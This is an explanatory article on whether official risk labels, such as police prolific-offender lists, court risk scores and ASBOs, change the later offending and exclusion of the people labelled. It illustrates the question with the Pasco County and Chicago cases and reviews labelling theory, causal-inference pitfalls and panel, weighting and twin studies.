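# Do Official Risk Labels Change the People They Describe? The Evidence on Offending and Exclusion, and What It Means for AI Scoring

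## What a risk designation is and how it could change a life

A risk designation, or risk label, is an official category, list entry or score band that marks a person as likely to do or suffer something bad. Judges consult these labels when deciding whom to hold before trial. Prison staff use them to set security levels, police to choose whom to watch, schools to identify pupils who may drop out, and lenders to turn down applicants. Since the 1930s, some sociologists have argued that official labels can help cause the behaviour they describe. Researchers who study deterrence tend to expect people to behave better when they know the authorities are watching. It is hard to tell which effect labels have because officials do not assign them at random.

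In September 2019 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began targeting 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki. The only charges against him were almost a year old, for sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorized bicycles. A state probation officer was already checking on him. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted, Part One* (2020) reports, based on dispatch logs, that deputies went to his home at least 21 times between that September and the following January. Deputies also looked for him at his mother's workplace, a friend's house and his gym. They acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble, and mostly asked about his friends. One night a deputy threatened to cite his 19-year-old sister for missing house numbers unless she let deputies search the home for him. His mother later paid $100 in fines for the house numbers and a broken-down car in the driveway. In January,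 a few hours after a visit, Rio had trouble breathing and collapsed. An emergency room doctor thought anxiety was the likely cause.

The Sheriff's Office defended its choice by pointing to Rio's "criminal network and associations" and said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. Four residents sued over the programme. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024) reported that the sheriff settled in December 2024, admitted that the visits had violated the Constitution and promised never to revive them. Wilson was writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the residents.

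Nobody can tell from this history whether the label made Rio more or less likely to steal another bicycle. The label effect is the difference between what happens to a labelled person and what would have happened to the same person without the label, and nobody could observe what Rio would have done if deputies had left him alone.

### Score, category, audience, treatment

The Pasco label bundled together four things that people who argue about risk labels often run into one.

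The office devised a program that gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. It raised the total score for missed court dates, probation violations, and appearing in five or more police reports, including as a witness or a victim.

The category was "prolific offender". Every three months a computer produced a pool of high scorers, and analysts chose 100 names from it by hand. Analysts and commanders also picked a "Top 5", which included Rio, and the office's manual gave no criteria for that choice. The category therefore depended only partly on the score. If an analyst chose Rio for reasons that weren't recorded in his file, a researcher can't find a comparable person without the label by comparing files. The manual also described prolific offenders as people who had "taken to a career of crime" and were "not likely to reform",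 which treats a points total as a judgement of character.

Other people also learned of the label. Deputies knew who was on the list, families found out when deputies came to the door, and neighbours could guess from the patrol cars. The manual included no way for residents to check whether they were on the list or to appeal.

The attached treatment is whatever an institution does because of the label. In Pasco that meant visits, fines and arrests, plus a palm-sized card with the contact details of 20 local agencies and charities. A deputy told the mother of Matthew Lott, another listed teenager, that because the system still classed him as a prolific offender, "he's going to keep getting checked on".

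Each of these parts can change independently. A court can keep its score and move the cut-off for "high risk". A school can respond to the same flag with tutoring or with suspension. Police can keep a list that nobody on it knows about. When a study finds that people in a high-risk tier fare worse, the cause may be entirely the weeks they spent in detention, rather than being called "high risk". Harm from either is a label effect in the broad sense, since neither would have happened without the label, but the remedies are quite different.

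Chicago's police also combined a risk label with offers of help and a threat. The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) describes the case of Robert McDaniel, who in 2013 had arrests for marijuana and street gambling but nothing violent on his record. Two officers and several companions came to his door and told him that an algorithm ranked him above 99.9 percent of the city's population for the chance of being shot or of having a shooting connected to him. They could not tell him which. A social worker offered help finding a job or getting mental health services, and the police warned him that they would be watching. Neighbours saw the police arrive, talk and leave without arresting anyone, and by McDaniel's account many of them took him for an informer. He says that people who did not believe his story later shot him in the knee. The reporter could not confirm the shooting from police records, so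 the evidence for it is McDaniel's word, the wounds he points to and an uncle who vouches for him.

### How a label could make a life worse

The oldest proposed explanation is that a label could change a person's life by changing their self-image and the company they keep. Triplett and Upton (2015), in *Labeling Theory*, trace this idea to a 1938 work by Frank Tannenbaum. In his account, a boy does something he considers fun and adults consider bad. If the conflict continues, the adults start to judge the boy rather than the act. Parents keep their children away from him, he notices, and in time he comes to see himself as they do. Tannenbaum called this process tagging and thought it led to further delinquency.

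In 1951 Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviance, and the field still uses the distinction. Primary deviance is the early rule-breaking that almost everyone commits, for many different reasons, and it is mostly minor and temporary. Secondary deviance is what a person does to defend against, or adjust to, other people's reaction to that early conduct. By then the original causes matter less, and the reaction causes much of the behaviour. Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that "criminal" tends to become a master status, one that overrides whatever else a person is. He also argued that the last step of a deviant career is joining a deviant group, which supplies the newcomer with motives and justifications.

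Labelling theory holds that official and social reactions to rule-breaking can make later rule-breaking more likely. It was popular in the 1960s and encouraged campaigns to divert young offenders from the courts, but it was in decline by the late 1970s. Critics pointed out that many labelled people never offend again, and that the theorists had neglected how differently individuals respond to the same reaction. Some of the later evidence on identity supports those critics. Triplett and Upton describe interviews that Paul Hirschfield published in 2008 with 20 young people from severely disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who averaged 5.7 arrests each. Arrest was too common there to damage a reputation, their families stood by them, and their opinion of themselves barely changed. Twenty interviews with repeatedly arrested people provide little evidence about the effect of a first label where arrest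 is rare, but they do show that labels don't automatically damage self-image.

A second body of work relies much less on self-image. Sampson and Laub, in *A Life-Course Theory of Cumulative Disadvantage and the Stability of Delinquency*, argued in 1997 that labelling theorists had focused on psychological change and paid too little attention to social structure. A criminal record limits people's opportunities however they see themselves. Sampson and Laub cite unions that refused ex-offenders as members, insurance bonds that lapsed if an employer knowingly hired someone with a criminal record, and a 1976 count that found only four American states let an ex-offender work as a barber without interference from the licensing agency. Many of the jobs affected were low-skilled ones that might have offered a way out of crime. Sampson and Laub call the build-up of such losses cumulative disadvantage.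 Failure at school makes steady work harder to get, and people without steady work or a stable marriage have less to hold them back from crime. In their analysis of 500 delinquent boys, longer confinement in youth was associated with less stable employment in adulthood, and confinement had little direct association with later crime once they controlled for job stability. Because the boys were locked up for months or years as well as labelled, the study is a poor guide to what a label does by itself.

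People can also exclude themselves because of a label. The sociologist Bruce Link and his colleagues, who studied psychiatric patients in the 1980s, pointed out that people absorb society's view of the mentally ill long before any diagnosis. A newly diagnosed patient therefore expects rejection, and may hide the diagnosis or stop seeing people. Link expected withdrawal to do the most harm, because patients who withdraw lose friends, income and self-esteem even if nobody has yet turned them away.

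Closer watching can add to a labelled person's record even if their behaviour doesn't change. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal on one of Pasco's dedicated enforcement teams, told the Tampa Bay Times that his squad looked for reasons to make arrests and would measure the grass with a tape if a family did not cooperate. McDaniel says that police came to the shop where he worked, had the owner open the safe, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. Besemer, Farrington and Bijleveld (2017), in *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, describe the same mechanism in families: if police pay more attention to the children of convicted parents, they will catch those children more often, whether or not the children offend more. A rise in recorded offences caused only by closer watching is a detection effect. It can still harm the person, because the extra arrest goes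 on their record. In Pasco it could also reinforce the label, since a visit might lead to an arrest and any arrest earned points.

Secondary sanctioning means that officials treat a person's later conduct more harshly because of an earlier label. Pasco's manual recommended that young prolific offenders face charges as adults. Two boys could commit the same theft, and one of them, because he was on the list, could leave court with an adult record that limits his opportunities.

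If the label is wrong at the start, these routes all follow the pattern that Merton (1948) described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a solvent bank fails because a rumour that it is insolvent makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Merton defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes behaviour which makes it come true, and he warned of the "reign of error" that follows when the prophet cites the outcome as proof. A sheriff whose deputies arrest listed teenagers more often than others can cite the arrests as evidence that the list was sound. In a footnote, Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself. For example, a warning flag looks mistaken if it gets a pupil good help and the pupil then graduates. Computer scientists now study both cases under the name performative prediction. Risk scores don't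 fit Merton's example exactly, because his rumour was plainly false, whereas a score expresses a probability. A label could raise a true chance of 20 percent to 30 percent without anyone having been wrong to begin with.

### How a label could make a life better

Deterrence theory holds that the threat of punishment keeps people from committing crimes. Williams and Hawkins, in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, stress that the threat works only through people's perception of it. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. A warning like the one McDaniel got acts on certainty, because it tells a person that the police will probably catch him next time. Deterrence theory therefore predicts that the warning will reduce offending, whereas labelling theory predicts an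 increase. A secret list cannot deter the people on it, because they don't know they are listed.

Tyler considers the effect real but usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in how people estimated their risk accounted for about five percent of the variation. Pasco's sheriff credited his programme with a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts, but property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. These are county totals, so they don't show what happened to the people on the list. Watching people can also reduce the number of offences they commit while increasing the share that police record.

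A label can also change a life by directing a scarce service to someone who would otherwise have missed it, provided that the service exists. In neighbouring Pinellas County, police who monitored teenagers with at least five felony arrests in a year brought social workers and counsellors on their visits, whereas Pasco had only the card. Even so, the Tampa Bay Times interviewed 21 families, and two parents who were having trouble with their children said they appreciated the deputies stepping in.

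A label can also protect people. The Chicago list was in part a warning to likely victims, and a judge who detains a dangerous defendant protects other people for as long as the detention lasts. Matthew Lott's case shows that it matters which label an institution acts on. State juvenile justice officials had noted at least seven times that he was harming himself or had suicidal thoughts, and the Sheriff's Office acknowledged that it could see a part of his file that marked him as a suicide risk. Deputies visited the house because of his "prolific offender" label, even after he had finished a residential programme, found a job and stayed out of trouble. The office named the card when asked what resources it had given him. He died by suicide in 2018, six weeks after one of the visits. His mother does not know why he did it, and the office rejected any link to its programme.

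By the 1990s several criminologists were asking when sanctions backfire rather than whether they work in general. Braithwaite (1993), in *Shame and Modernity*, distinguishes two ways of shaming an offender. Stigmatization treats the person as irredeemable and makes him an outcast, which adds to the appeal of criminal subcultures. Reintegrative shaming condemns the deed within a relationship of respect and ends with a ceremony that lifts the label. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argues that punishment provokes defiance, a net rise in offending, if the person thinks it unfair, feels that it stigmatizes him and not just his act, refuses to feel ashamed and has weak ties to the community that punishes him. Sherman expected punishment to deter when none of these conditions held and to have little effect when only some did. Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient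 Deterrence*, judges that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions, though he keeps deterrence as a fallback for when better strategies have failed.

### Labels for past acts and labels for predicted acts

Nearly all of these theorists had in mind people who had already done something. A court convicts someone on evidence about a past act, and the defendant can contest that evidence. A risk score labels someone for an act that has not happened, so they cannot offer an alibi. The score usually rests on how often people with similar histories have offended, and good behaviour may not change it quickly. Dalanea Taylor, another Pasco target, had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies said they would go on monitoring her for a "couple of years".

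A prediction could do more harm than a conviction because it almost automatically meets three of Sherman's conditions. A burden imposed for something a person hasn't done is likely to feel unfair, and because there is no act, the judgment falls on the person, who has nothing to be ashamed of. Braithwaite's remedy of condemning the deed and forgiving the doer can't be applied either, since there is no deed. But a prediction could also do less harm. Employers and licensing boards can often see a conviction but rarely see a police or court risk score, so a score should be less likely to lead to lost jobs. And if only an official reads the score, it can't change how the person sees themselves.

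In practice the two kinds of label overlap. Pasco's analysts based their predictions on arrests. Courts mostly score people who already face charges or have convictions, so comparing high and low scorers in court measures the score's effect beyond that of a record.

Most of the long-run evidence concerns arrests, convictions and time in custody. In a typical study, Besemer and colleagues asked whether London men born in 1953 and 1954 reported more offending between the ages of 27 and 32 if they had been convicted between 19 and 26. Far fewer researchers have followed people who differ only in a score or a place on a list. Applying the findings on convictions to scores is therefore an inference, and testing it requires that kind of comparison.

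## Why labelled people do worse even when the label does nothing

A label's effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the label and the same person's outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs, as in Rio Wojtecki's case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same difficulty with schooling in *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021). A person either finishes high school or doesn't, so nobody can compare that person's earnings on both paths. Following more people doesn't help, because half of the outcomes would still be missing. Textbooks, including the chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

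Researchers can't observe how labelled people would have done without the label, so they estimate average effects by comparing them with other people. People without the label are usually a poor comparison, because officials label people they already think are risky, and officials are often right. This existing difference between the two groups is called selection.

### A gap with no label effect

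Suppose a court might label any of 10,000 people, and the label changes nobody's behaviour. Half of a riskier group of 2,000 will reoffend, and so will one in ten of a safer group of 8,000. Court staff cannot see who belongs to which group, but they guess fairly well, and they label 70 percent of the riskier group and 10 percent of the safer one.

| | Labelled | Of whom reoffend | Unlabelled | Of whom reoffend |
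|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier group | 1,400 | 700 | 600 | 300 |
| Safer group | 800 | 80 | 7,200 | 720 |
| Everyone | 2,200 | 780 (35.5%) | 7,800 | 1,020 (13.1%) |

Labelled people reoffend at 2.7 times the rate of unlabelled people, even though the label has no effect. The gap would be wider if the staff guessed better. If they labelled exactly the 2,000 riskier people, 50 percent of labelled people would reoffend, compared with 10 percent of unlabelled people.

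Now suppose the label does harm and raises every labelled person's chance of reoffending by 5 percentage points. The labelled rate becomes 40.5 percent and the ratio 3.1. If the label instead lowers the chance by 5 points, the rate is 30.5 percent and the ratio 2.3. In all three cases, labelled people reoffend at roughly two to three times the rate of unlabelled people, so someone who had only the raw rates could not tell whether the label was harmful, useless or helpful. The label would have to prevent almost two-thirds of labelled people's reoffending to close the gap.

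The arithmetic splits the raw gap into two parts:

raw gap = average effect on the labelled + selection

In the harmful case, labelled people reoffend at 40.5 percent and unlabelled people at 13.1 percent, a gap of 27.4 points. Without the label, the labelled people would have reoffended at 35.5 percent, so the label raises their rate by 5 points on average. The other 22.4 points would exist without it. A researcher with real data can observe the 40.5 and 13.1 percent rates, but nobody can observe the 35.5 percent rate, and every study of label effects is an attempt to estimate it.

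Selection can even make a helpful treatment look harmful. In a made-up example in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, ventilators would add an average of 0.6 years to the lives of ten patients. A doctor who knows how each patient will respond puts only the five who will benefit on ventilators, yet those five live 0.4 years less on average than the other five. Similarly, a school that flags its most troubled pupils and helps them well could look harmful because those pupils still do worse than the others.

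### Whose average

In the 5-point example, the label affected everyone equally, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that it does nothing to the riskier group, who may already have long records, and adds 10 points to the safer group's chance of reoffending. The size of the label's effect then depends on which people we average over.

The average effect on the labelled covers only the 2,200 people who got the label. It is 3.6 points, because 800 of them come from the safer group. This average is relevant to whether the court should drop the label. The average effect across all 10,000 people is 8 points, which would be the average effect if the court labelled everybody.

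A local effect holds only for the people whose label depended on a particular cut-off, date or judge. The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed in 1994 that, under fairly mild conditions, a natural experiment can identify the average effect among the people whose treatment it changed. If a slightly looser rule would mostly add people from the safer group, a study of those borderline cases would find an effect close to 10 points. The limit matters a good deal for risk labels, because a person just over the line may respond quite differently from a person at the top of the list.

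### Why similar records are not enough

Researchers can reduce selection bias by comparing labelled people with unlabelled people whose files look alike, but how much this helps depends on the files. Suppose that court records put 80 percent of each group in the right category, and that their errors are unrelated to who gets the label. A researcher compares labelled and unlabelled people within each recorded category, then averages the two gaps, weighting each by the number of labelled people in that category. In the example where the label does nothing, this cuts the gap only from 22.4 points to 19.3, because staff know things that the files omit and still label the riskier people among those whose files look the same.

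*Formal Processing and Future Delinquency* (Smith and Paternoster, 1990) shows this problem in real cases. It studied 3,180 youths who came before Florida's juvenile intake offices in 1979 for felonies or misdemeanours. Intake staff recommended about half for court and diverted the rest. Among those followed for at least a year, 36 percent of the court group returned to intake on a new charge, compared with 23 percent of the diverted group. But the court group had started with an average of 1.94 earlier referrals, compared with 0.66 for the diverted group, and 58 percent of them faced a felony charge, compared with 21 percent of the others.

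Controlling for these differences, and for age, sex, race, family and county crime rates, reduced the 13-point gap to about 5 points, by a rough conversion of their estimate. The remaining gap was statistically significant, and earlier researchers had often taken such results as support for labelling theory. Smith and Paternoster then modelled the intake decision as well, to allow for factors missing from the data that influenced both the decision and later offending. An intake officer might know, for example, that a boy's brother had a criminal record. With that allowance, the estimated effect of court turned slightly negative and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Several versions of the correction gave the same result.

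The correction has weaknesses too. It assumes that some factors affect whether a youth goes to court but not whether he reoffends. For these, Smith and Paternoster used the office's caseload, the number of diversion programmes nearby, certain counties and whether the charge was a felony. The felony charge is a doubtful choice, since the seriousness of one offence could well predict the next. They concede that nobody can prove such assumptions. The corrected estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the 5-point rise it replaced. The study therefore removes a piece of evidence for a label effect without showing that the effect is zero. Smith and Paternoster likewise put the burden of proof on anyone who claims an effect, but added that they did not necessarily believe there was none.

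Economists had received a similar warning in 1986, when LaLonde compared the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme with estimates from standard statistical methods applied to non-experimental data. The two differed systematically.

### When the measure itself depends on the label

A label can raise arrest rates without changing anyone's behaviour if police watch labelled people more closely. Suppose 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled people are alike in every other way, and 40 percent of each group commit an offence. If police catch 40 percent of the labelled offenders and 25 percent of the unlabelled ones, the arrest rates are 16 percent and 10 percent. Judged by arrests, the label would seem to have raised offending by 60 percent. Assigning the label at random would not remove this detection effect, because police would still watch the labelled group more closely.

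Higher detection rates can also hide a benefit of the label. If close watching deterred some labelled people and cut the share who offended by a quarter, to 30 percent, police who caught 40 percent of those offenders would arrest 12 percent of the group. That would still be a higher arrest rate than among unlabelled people.

*Under the Radar or Under Arrest* (Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, 2019) comes close to a real version of this example. The researchers interviewed 532 California boys soon after a first arrest, and 99 who had never been arrested but admitted to similar acts. They weighted the groups to match at the start on 24 characteristics, from IQ to friends' delinquency. When they interviewed the boys again six months later, police had arrested none of the 99 but had rearrested between 14 and 28 percent of the others, depending on how the justice system had handled the first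 case. The difference remained after accounting for what the boys said they had done. But the comparison boys were chosen partly because they had never been arrested, and some may have been more careful, or lived on quieter streets, in ways that the 24 characteristics missed.

*Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (Liberman, Kirk and Kim, 2014), a Chicago study, points the same way. It matched 43 youths with a first arrest to 126 similar youths with none. The first arrest raised both later offending and later arrests, but the effect on arrests was much larger and mostly separate from any change in behaviour. The researchers attribute the extra arrests to how officials respond to a labelled youth. Officials may watch the youth more closely, or be readier to arrest for the same act, which would be secondary sanctioning. With 43 arrested youths, the exact size of either effect is uncertain.

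Official records reflect behaviour less directly as a case moves through the system. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports that, of people who left prison in 34 American states in 2012, 71 percent had a new arrest within five years, 54 percent had a new conviction and 46 percent had gone back to prison. A conviction requires more proof than an arrest, but it still depends on the police having noticed the offence. A return to prison may follow a breach of parole rules with no new crime. The choice of measure can therefore change a study's result. In work by Harding and colleagues that the National Academies describe, imprisonment raised later returns to prison but not later convictions, and breaches of supervision rules explained the difference.

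Self-reports of offending don't depend on police attention, but they have their own errors. People forget minor offences, misdate others and drop out of long studies. People on probation also have a reason to hide what they have done. In a long-running British study, men with several convictions were more likely to under-report them. If labelled people hide more than unlabelled people do, self-reports will understate the harm a label does, whereas arrest records tend to overstate it.

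Reports from victims do not depend on whom the police are watching. But victims often cannot say who committed the crime, so their reports are a better measure of crime in an area than of offending by the people on a list. They also miss offences such as drug possession, where nobody comes forward to complain.

A rise in both self-reported offending and arrests is therefore better evidence of changed behaviour than a rise in either alone. If only arrests rise, it is more likely that officials have changed what they do. The National Academies also recommend measuring how often and how seriously people offend, and how long they go before a new offence, as well as whether they reoffend.

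### With or without what?

"The effect of the label" is incomplete until a study says what it compares the label with.

A study can isolate the effect of a label by comparing people who differ only in whether they have it. For example, two defendants would go home under identical conditions, with "high risk" written in only one of their files. Such pairs are rare because institutions mostly create labels to act on them.

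Most studies compare people who receive both a label and its attached treatment, such as detention, with people who receive neither. A court can use the result to decide whether to keep the whole arrangement, but not which part of it to change.

Researchers could also compare people who know about their label with people whose label is secret. In Chicago, the police would have visited some of the people on the list to tell them they were on it, as they did with Robert McDaniel, and left the others unvisited. Any difference between the groups would come from the visit and its consequences. The comparison would miss any harm that the police inflict equally on everyone on the list.

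The results of Beardslee and colleagues depend heavily on the comparison group. After six months, 53 percent of the boys formally found guilty in juvenile court reported violence, clearly more than the 30 percent among boys whose cases ended in a minor sanction and a dismissal. Among boys who had never been arrested, the figure was 37 percent, which was not significantly different from 53 percent in the main analysis. For theft and property crime, the boys with dismissed cases did better than the boys with no arrest, at 23 percent against 42. The same data can therefore support the claim that contact with the justice system reduces offending, makes no difference or increases it, depending on the kind of contact, the offence and the comparison. The Florida study is limited in a similar way, because the diverted youths had already come to the authorities' attention. Smith and Paternoster could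 test whether court adds harm after a first official contact, but not whether that contact is itself harmful.

Researchers have four main ways of standing in for the outcome that nobody can observe, and each depends on an assumption.

| Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Matching or weighting | Without the label, labelled and unlabelled people with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same average outcomes |
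| Random assignment | Chance alone decides who gets the label or treatment, and most people receive what chance gave them |
| Regression discontinuity | Without the label, people just on either side of the cut-off score or date would have had the same average outcomes |
| Judge assignment | Cases reach judges almost at random, and a stricter judge affects the defendant only through the decision under study |

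## Studies that follow labelled and unlabelled people for years

Much of the long-run evidence on labels comes from panel studies, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly over several years. When officials arrest or convict some of them between two interviews, researchers can compare how those people changed with how the others changed. Officials do not pick people at random, so each study needs some way of dealing with selection.

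### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

The simplest adjustment needs three periods. Researchers measure offending in the first, note who gets a label in the second and measure offending again in the third. Then they fit an equation of this kind:

later offending = a + b × label + c × earlier offending + other recorded factors + everything else

The number b is the gap between labelled and unlabelled people who started at the same level. It equals the effect of the label only if "everything else" is unrelated to who got the label.

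Besemer and colleagues applied this design to 270 of the London men born in 1953 and 1954, none of whom had a conviction before their 19th birthday. Courts convicted 31 of them between ages 19 and 26. After adjusting for the offences the men had admitted to at ages 15 to 18, the study found that the convicted men reported about two and a half times as many offences at ages 27 to 32 as the unconvicted men.

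Timing is a problem in this design. Bernburg and Krohn (2003), in *Labeling, Life Chances, and Adult Crime*, studied young men from Rochester, New York. They counted police and court interventions between the ages of 13½ and 16½, and controlled for offending at 14 to 16. Besemer and colleagues point out that some of that offending may have come after the intervention, in which case the control removes part of the effect being studied. Besemer and colleagues avoided this by controlling only for offending up to 18, but their control misses later offending that began before a conviction. If a man started stealing at 20 and was convicted at 22, their analysis would attribute the earlier change in his offending to the conviction.

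Researchers can also check whether people's behaviour was already getting worse before the label. Donald West and David Farrington, who ran the London study, looked separately at boys first convicted after 16. Those boys' offending had not worsened between 14 and 16, but it did later. This makes a long-standing difference less likely as an explanation, but it does not show whether the conviction or the worse behaviour came first.

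### Matching and weighting

Labelled people differ from others in more than their earlier offending. Ideally, researchers would pair each labelled person with an unlabelled one whose file is identical, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics already give more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore usually use the data to estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with their recorded characteristics gets the label, and match people with similar scores. The matched groups should then have about the same mix of recorded characteristics, although the two people in a pair may differ considerably.

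Weighting uses the same probability but keeps everyone in the study. Suppose 100 boys each have an 80 percent chance of going to court, and another 100 each have a 20 percent chance. The court group will contain about 80 boys from the first hundred and 20 from the second, and the diverted group will contain about 20 and 80. Researchers weight each boy by one divided by the probability of what happened to him. A boy from the first hundred who went to court counts 1.25 times, and a diverted boy from the same hundred counts five times. After weighting, each group represents 100 boys of each type, so the groups no longer differ in risk.

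This comparison fails if some boys are certain to go to court, because the diverted group has nobody like them. The Crossroads Study addressed this by recruiting only boys whose charges had, on average, led to formal processing 35 to 65 percent of the time in earlier years. Its sample, described in *Labeling effects of initial juvenile justice system processing decision on youth interpersonal ties* (Rowan, Fine and colleagues, 2023), was 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 who had been arrested for the first time in California, Pennsylvania or Louisiana. About 45 percent were formally processed, which meant hearings before a judge and usually six to 12 months of supervision. Officials diverted the others, who had to do something like write an apology or perform community service.

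Rowan and colleagues built their weights from 33 characteristics. Before weighting, the two groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation on eight of them, including school suspensions and maturity. After weighting, no difference was that large. Cauffman and colleagues had used the same approach on the Crossroads boys in 2021, and concluded that formal processing increased later offending and harmed the boys' development.

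The balance check covers only the 33 measured characteristics, which may not reflect whether a boy was rude to the intake officer or whether a parent came to the interview. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the treatment that came with it, because the boys who went to court also got months of supervision.

### Comparing twins

Twins offer a way to control for things that no interviewer has recorded. They grow up in the same home and neighbourhood at the same time, and identical twins also share their genes. If officials label one twin and not the other, the unlabelled twin's later behaviour is a reasonable guide to how the labelled one would have behaved. In equation form:

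difference in later offending = b × difference in label + c × difference in recorded characteristics + whatever else differs between the twins

Anything the twins share cancels out. Pairs in which both twins or neither was labelled contribute nothing to b, so the estimate depends entirely on pairs in which only one twin was labelled.

In *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,903 twins from a sample born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. At 18, the twins reported in private which of 13 kinds of misbehaviour, from lying and truancy to robbery, they had engaged in over the past year. They reported about two on average. The researchers looked at three kinds of contact with the justice system: a night in custody, a caution or conviction before the age of 17, and an anti-social behaviour order (ASBO).

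The ASBO, which Britain no longer uses, was close to a pure risk label. It was a civil order that the government said was not meant as punishment. Neighbours or shopkeepers could start the process by complaining to the police. The order could ban a person from particular places for at least two years, and breaking it could lead to prosecution.

The table gives the number of extra kinds of misbehaviour that labelled twins reported. The controls include delinquency at 12, behaviour problems, self-control and IQ.

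| Contact | All twins, no controls | All twins, with controls | Within pairs, with controls | Within identical pairs, with controls | Identical pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in custody | 3.65 | 2.40 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 26 |
| ASBO | 4.23 | 2.75 | 2.99 | 3.98 | 6 |
| Caution or conviction before 17 | 2.33 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 29 |

The figures for cautions and convictions are the most trustworthy, because they come from dated police records and the label clearly came first. Controls and the twin comparison together remove about 70 percent of the raw gap. The remaining gap among identical twins is about 0.7 more kinds of misbehaviour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 1.5.

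The two larger effects may partly reflect misbehaviour that led to custody or an ASBO. Interviewers asked the twins at 18 whether they had ever spent a night in custody or received an ASBO, but not when. Some may have done so in the same year as the misbehaviour they reported, and because of it. Motz and colleagues think this was rare for ASBOs, since children could get them from the age of 10.

The researchers may also have inflated the figures for cautions and convictions by dropping 69 people whose first caution or conviction came after their 17th birthday. They dropped these people because they could not tell whether the caution or conviction came before or after the misbehaviour. These people would have counted as unlabelled and were probably among the worse-behaved of that group, so leaving them out makes the unlabelled twins look better than they should.

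Comparing twins also doesn't show why officials caught only one of them. One twin may have fallen in with a different crowd at 14, which would lead to both the caution and the later offending. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the labelled twin stayed the same while the other was frightened into behaving. The unlabelled twins behaved about as their record at 12 predicted, while the labelled ones did worse than predicted.

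Motz and colleagues describe an earlier twin study by Nedelec and Silver (2018), which compared American twins on police stops and arrests and found no association with offending in adulthood. That study had about half as many pairs as theirs and measured offending at least six years after the police contact. It could have missed a modest effect, or the effect could have faded by then.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

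Controls, weighting and twin comparisons all leave some differences between labelled and unlabelled people unmeasured. A sensitivity test estimates how large such a difference would have to be to produce the whole result if the label had no effect.

Suppose 24 percent of labelled people reoffend, compared with 20 percent of a matched unlabelled group. An unrecorded trait, such as having a friend who steals cars, could produce this gap even if the label had no effect. If the trait doubles a person's chance of reoffending from 16 to 32 percent, and half of the labelled people and a quarter of the unlabelled people have it, the two rates would be exactly 24 and 20 percent. A hidden difference of that size is plausible. Among the Florida youths whom Smith and Paternoster studied, a felony charge was almost three times as common in the court group as in the diverted group.

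Suppose that 40 percent of labelled people reoffend. Having a friend who steals cars cannot explain this gap, because even if every labelled person had such a friend, their rate would reach only 32 percent. A trait that quadrupled the risk could explain it, but only if about 83 percent of labelled people had the trait, against 25 percent of the others. A careful study would be less likely to miss a trait that important. Hidden differences are therefore less likely to account for a large effect than a small one, however many people are in the study.

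For matched pairs, the test measures how much more likely one member could have been to get the label before the result is in doubt. The ASBO figure for identical twins depends on six pairs. Suppose the twin with the order reported more misbehaviour in all six. If the order did nothing and chance had picked which twin got it, this would happen once in 64 times, and most researchers would take that as evidence of an effect. But if the worse-behaved twin was already twice as likely to get the order, it would happen about once in 11 times. A fairly small hidden difference between the twins would therefore be enough to undo the result.

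### Friends, school and self-image

Labelling theorists proposed that a label affects later behaviour through a person's friends, opportunities and view of themselves. Researchers test this by adding one of these factors to their statistical model and seeing how much the label's estimated effect shrinks.

Restivo and Lanier (2015), in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory*, tested all three together. They used interviews with 677 American children from high-risk backgrounds at about 12, 14 and 15. By the second interview, 23 percent reported an arrest. Allowing for earlier delinquency, these children scored 0.28 points higher than the others on a delinquency scale at 15, nearly half a standard deviation. The researchers then added each step in turn:

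| Step added to the equation | Remaining effect of arrest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Negative self-image | 0.27 |
| Expectations about school and jobs | 0.22 |
| Delinquent friends | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.13 |

Friends account for the largest share of the effect, and self-image for almost none. The self-image result agrees with Hirschfield's interviews, but the test was weak. It measured whether the children felt useless or like failures, and a boy could think of himself as a delinquent and still feel good about himself.

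The figure for friends is probably too high. The children described their friends and their own offending in the same interview, so some may have begun to offend more first and then chosen friends who did the same. Bernburg, Krohn and Rivera reached a similar estimate in 2006 using the Rochester data. Restivo and Lanier report that delinquent friends explained nearly half of the link between juvenile justice intervention and later delinquency in that study.

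The Crossroads interviews show the order of events more clearly, because every six months for three years the boys named up to five close friends and said which were new. Rowan and colleagues counted a friend as deviant if the friend had ever used drugs or been arrested, jailed or detained. Formally processed boys gained new deviant friends at a 17 percent higher rate than diverted boys, and other new friends at a 10 percent lower rate. The boys gained less than one deviant friend per interview on average, so the 17 percent difference amounts to well under one extra friend over the three years. The two groups lost existing friends at about the same rate.

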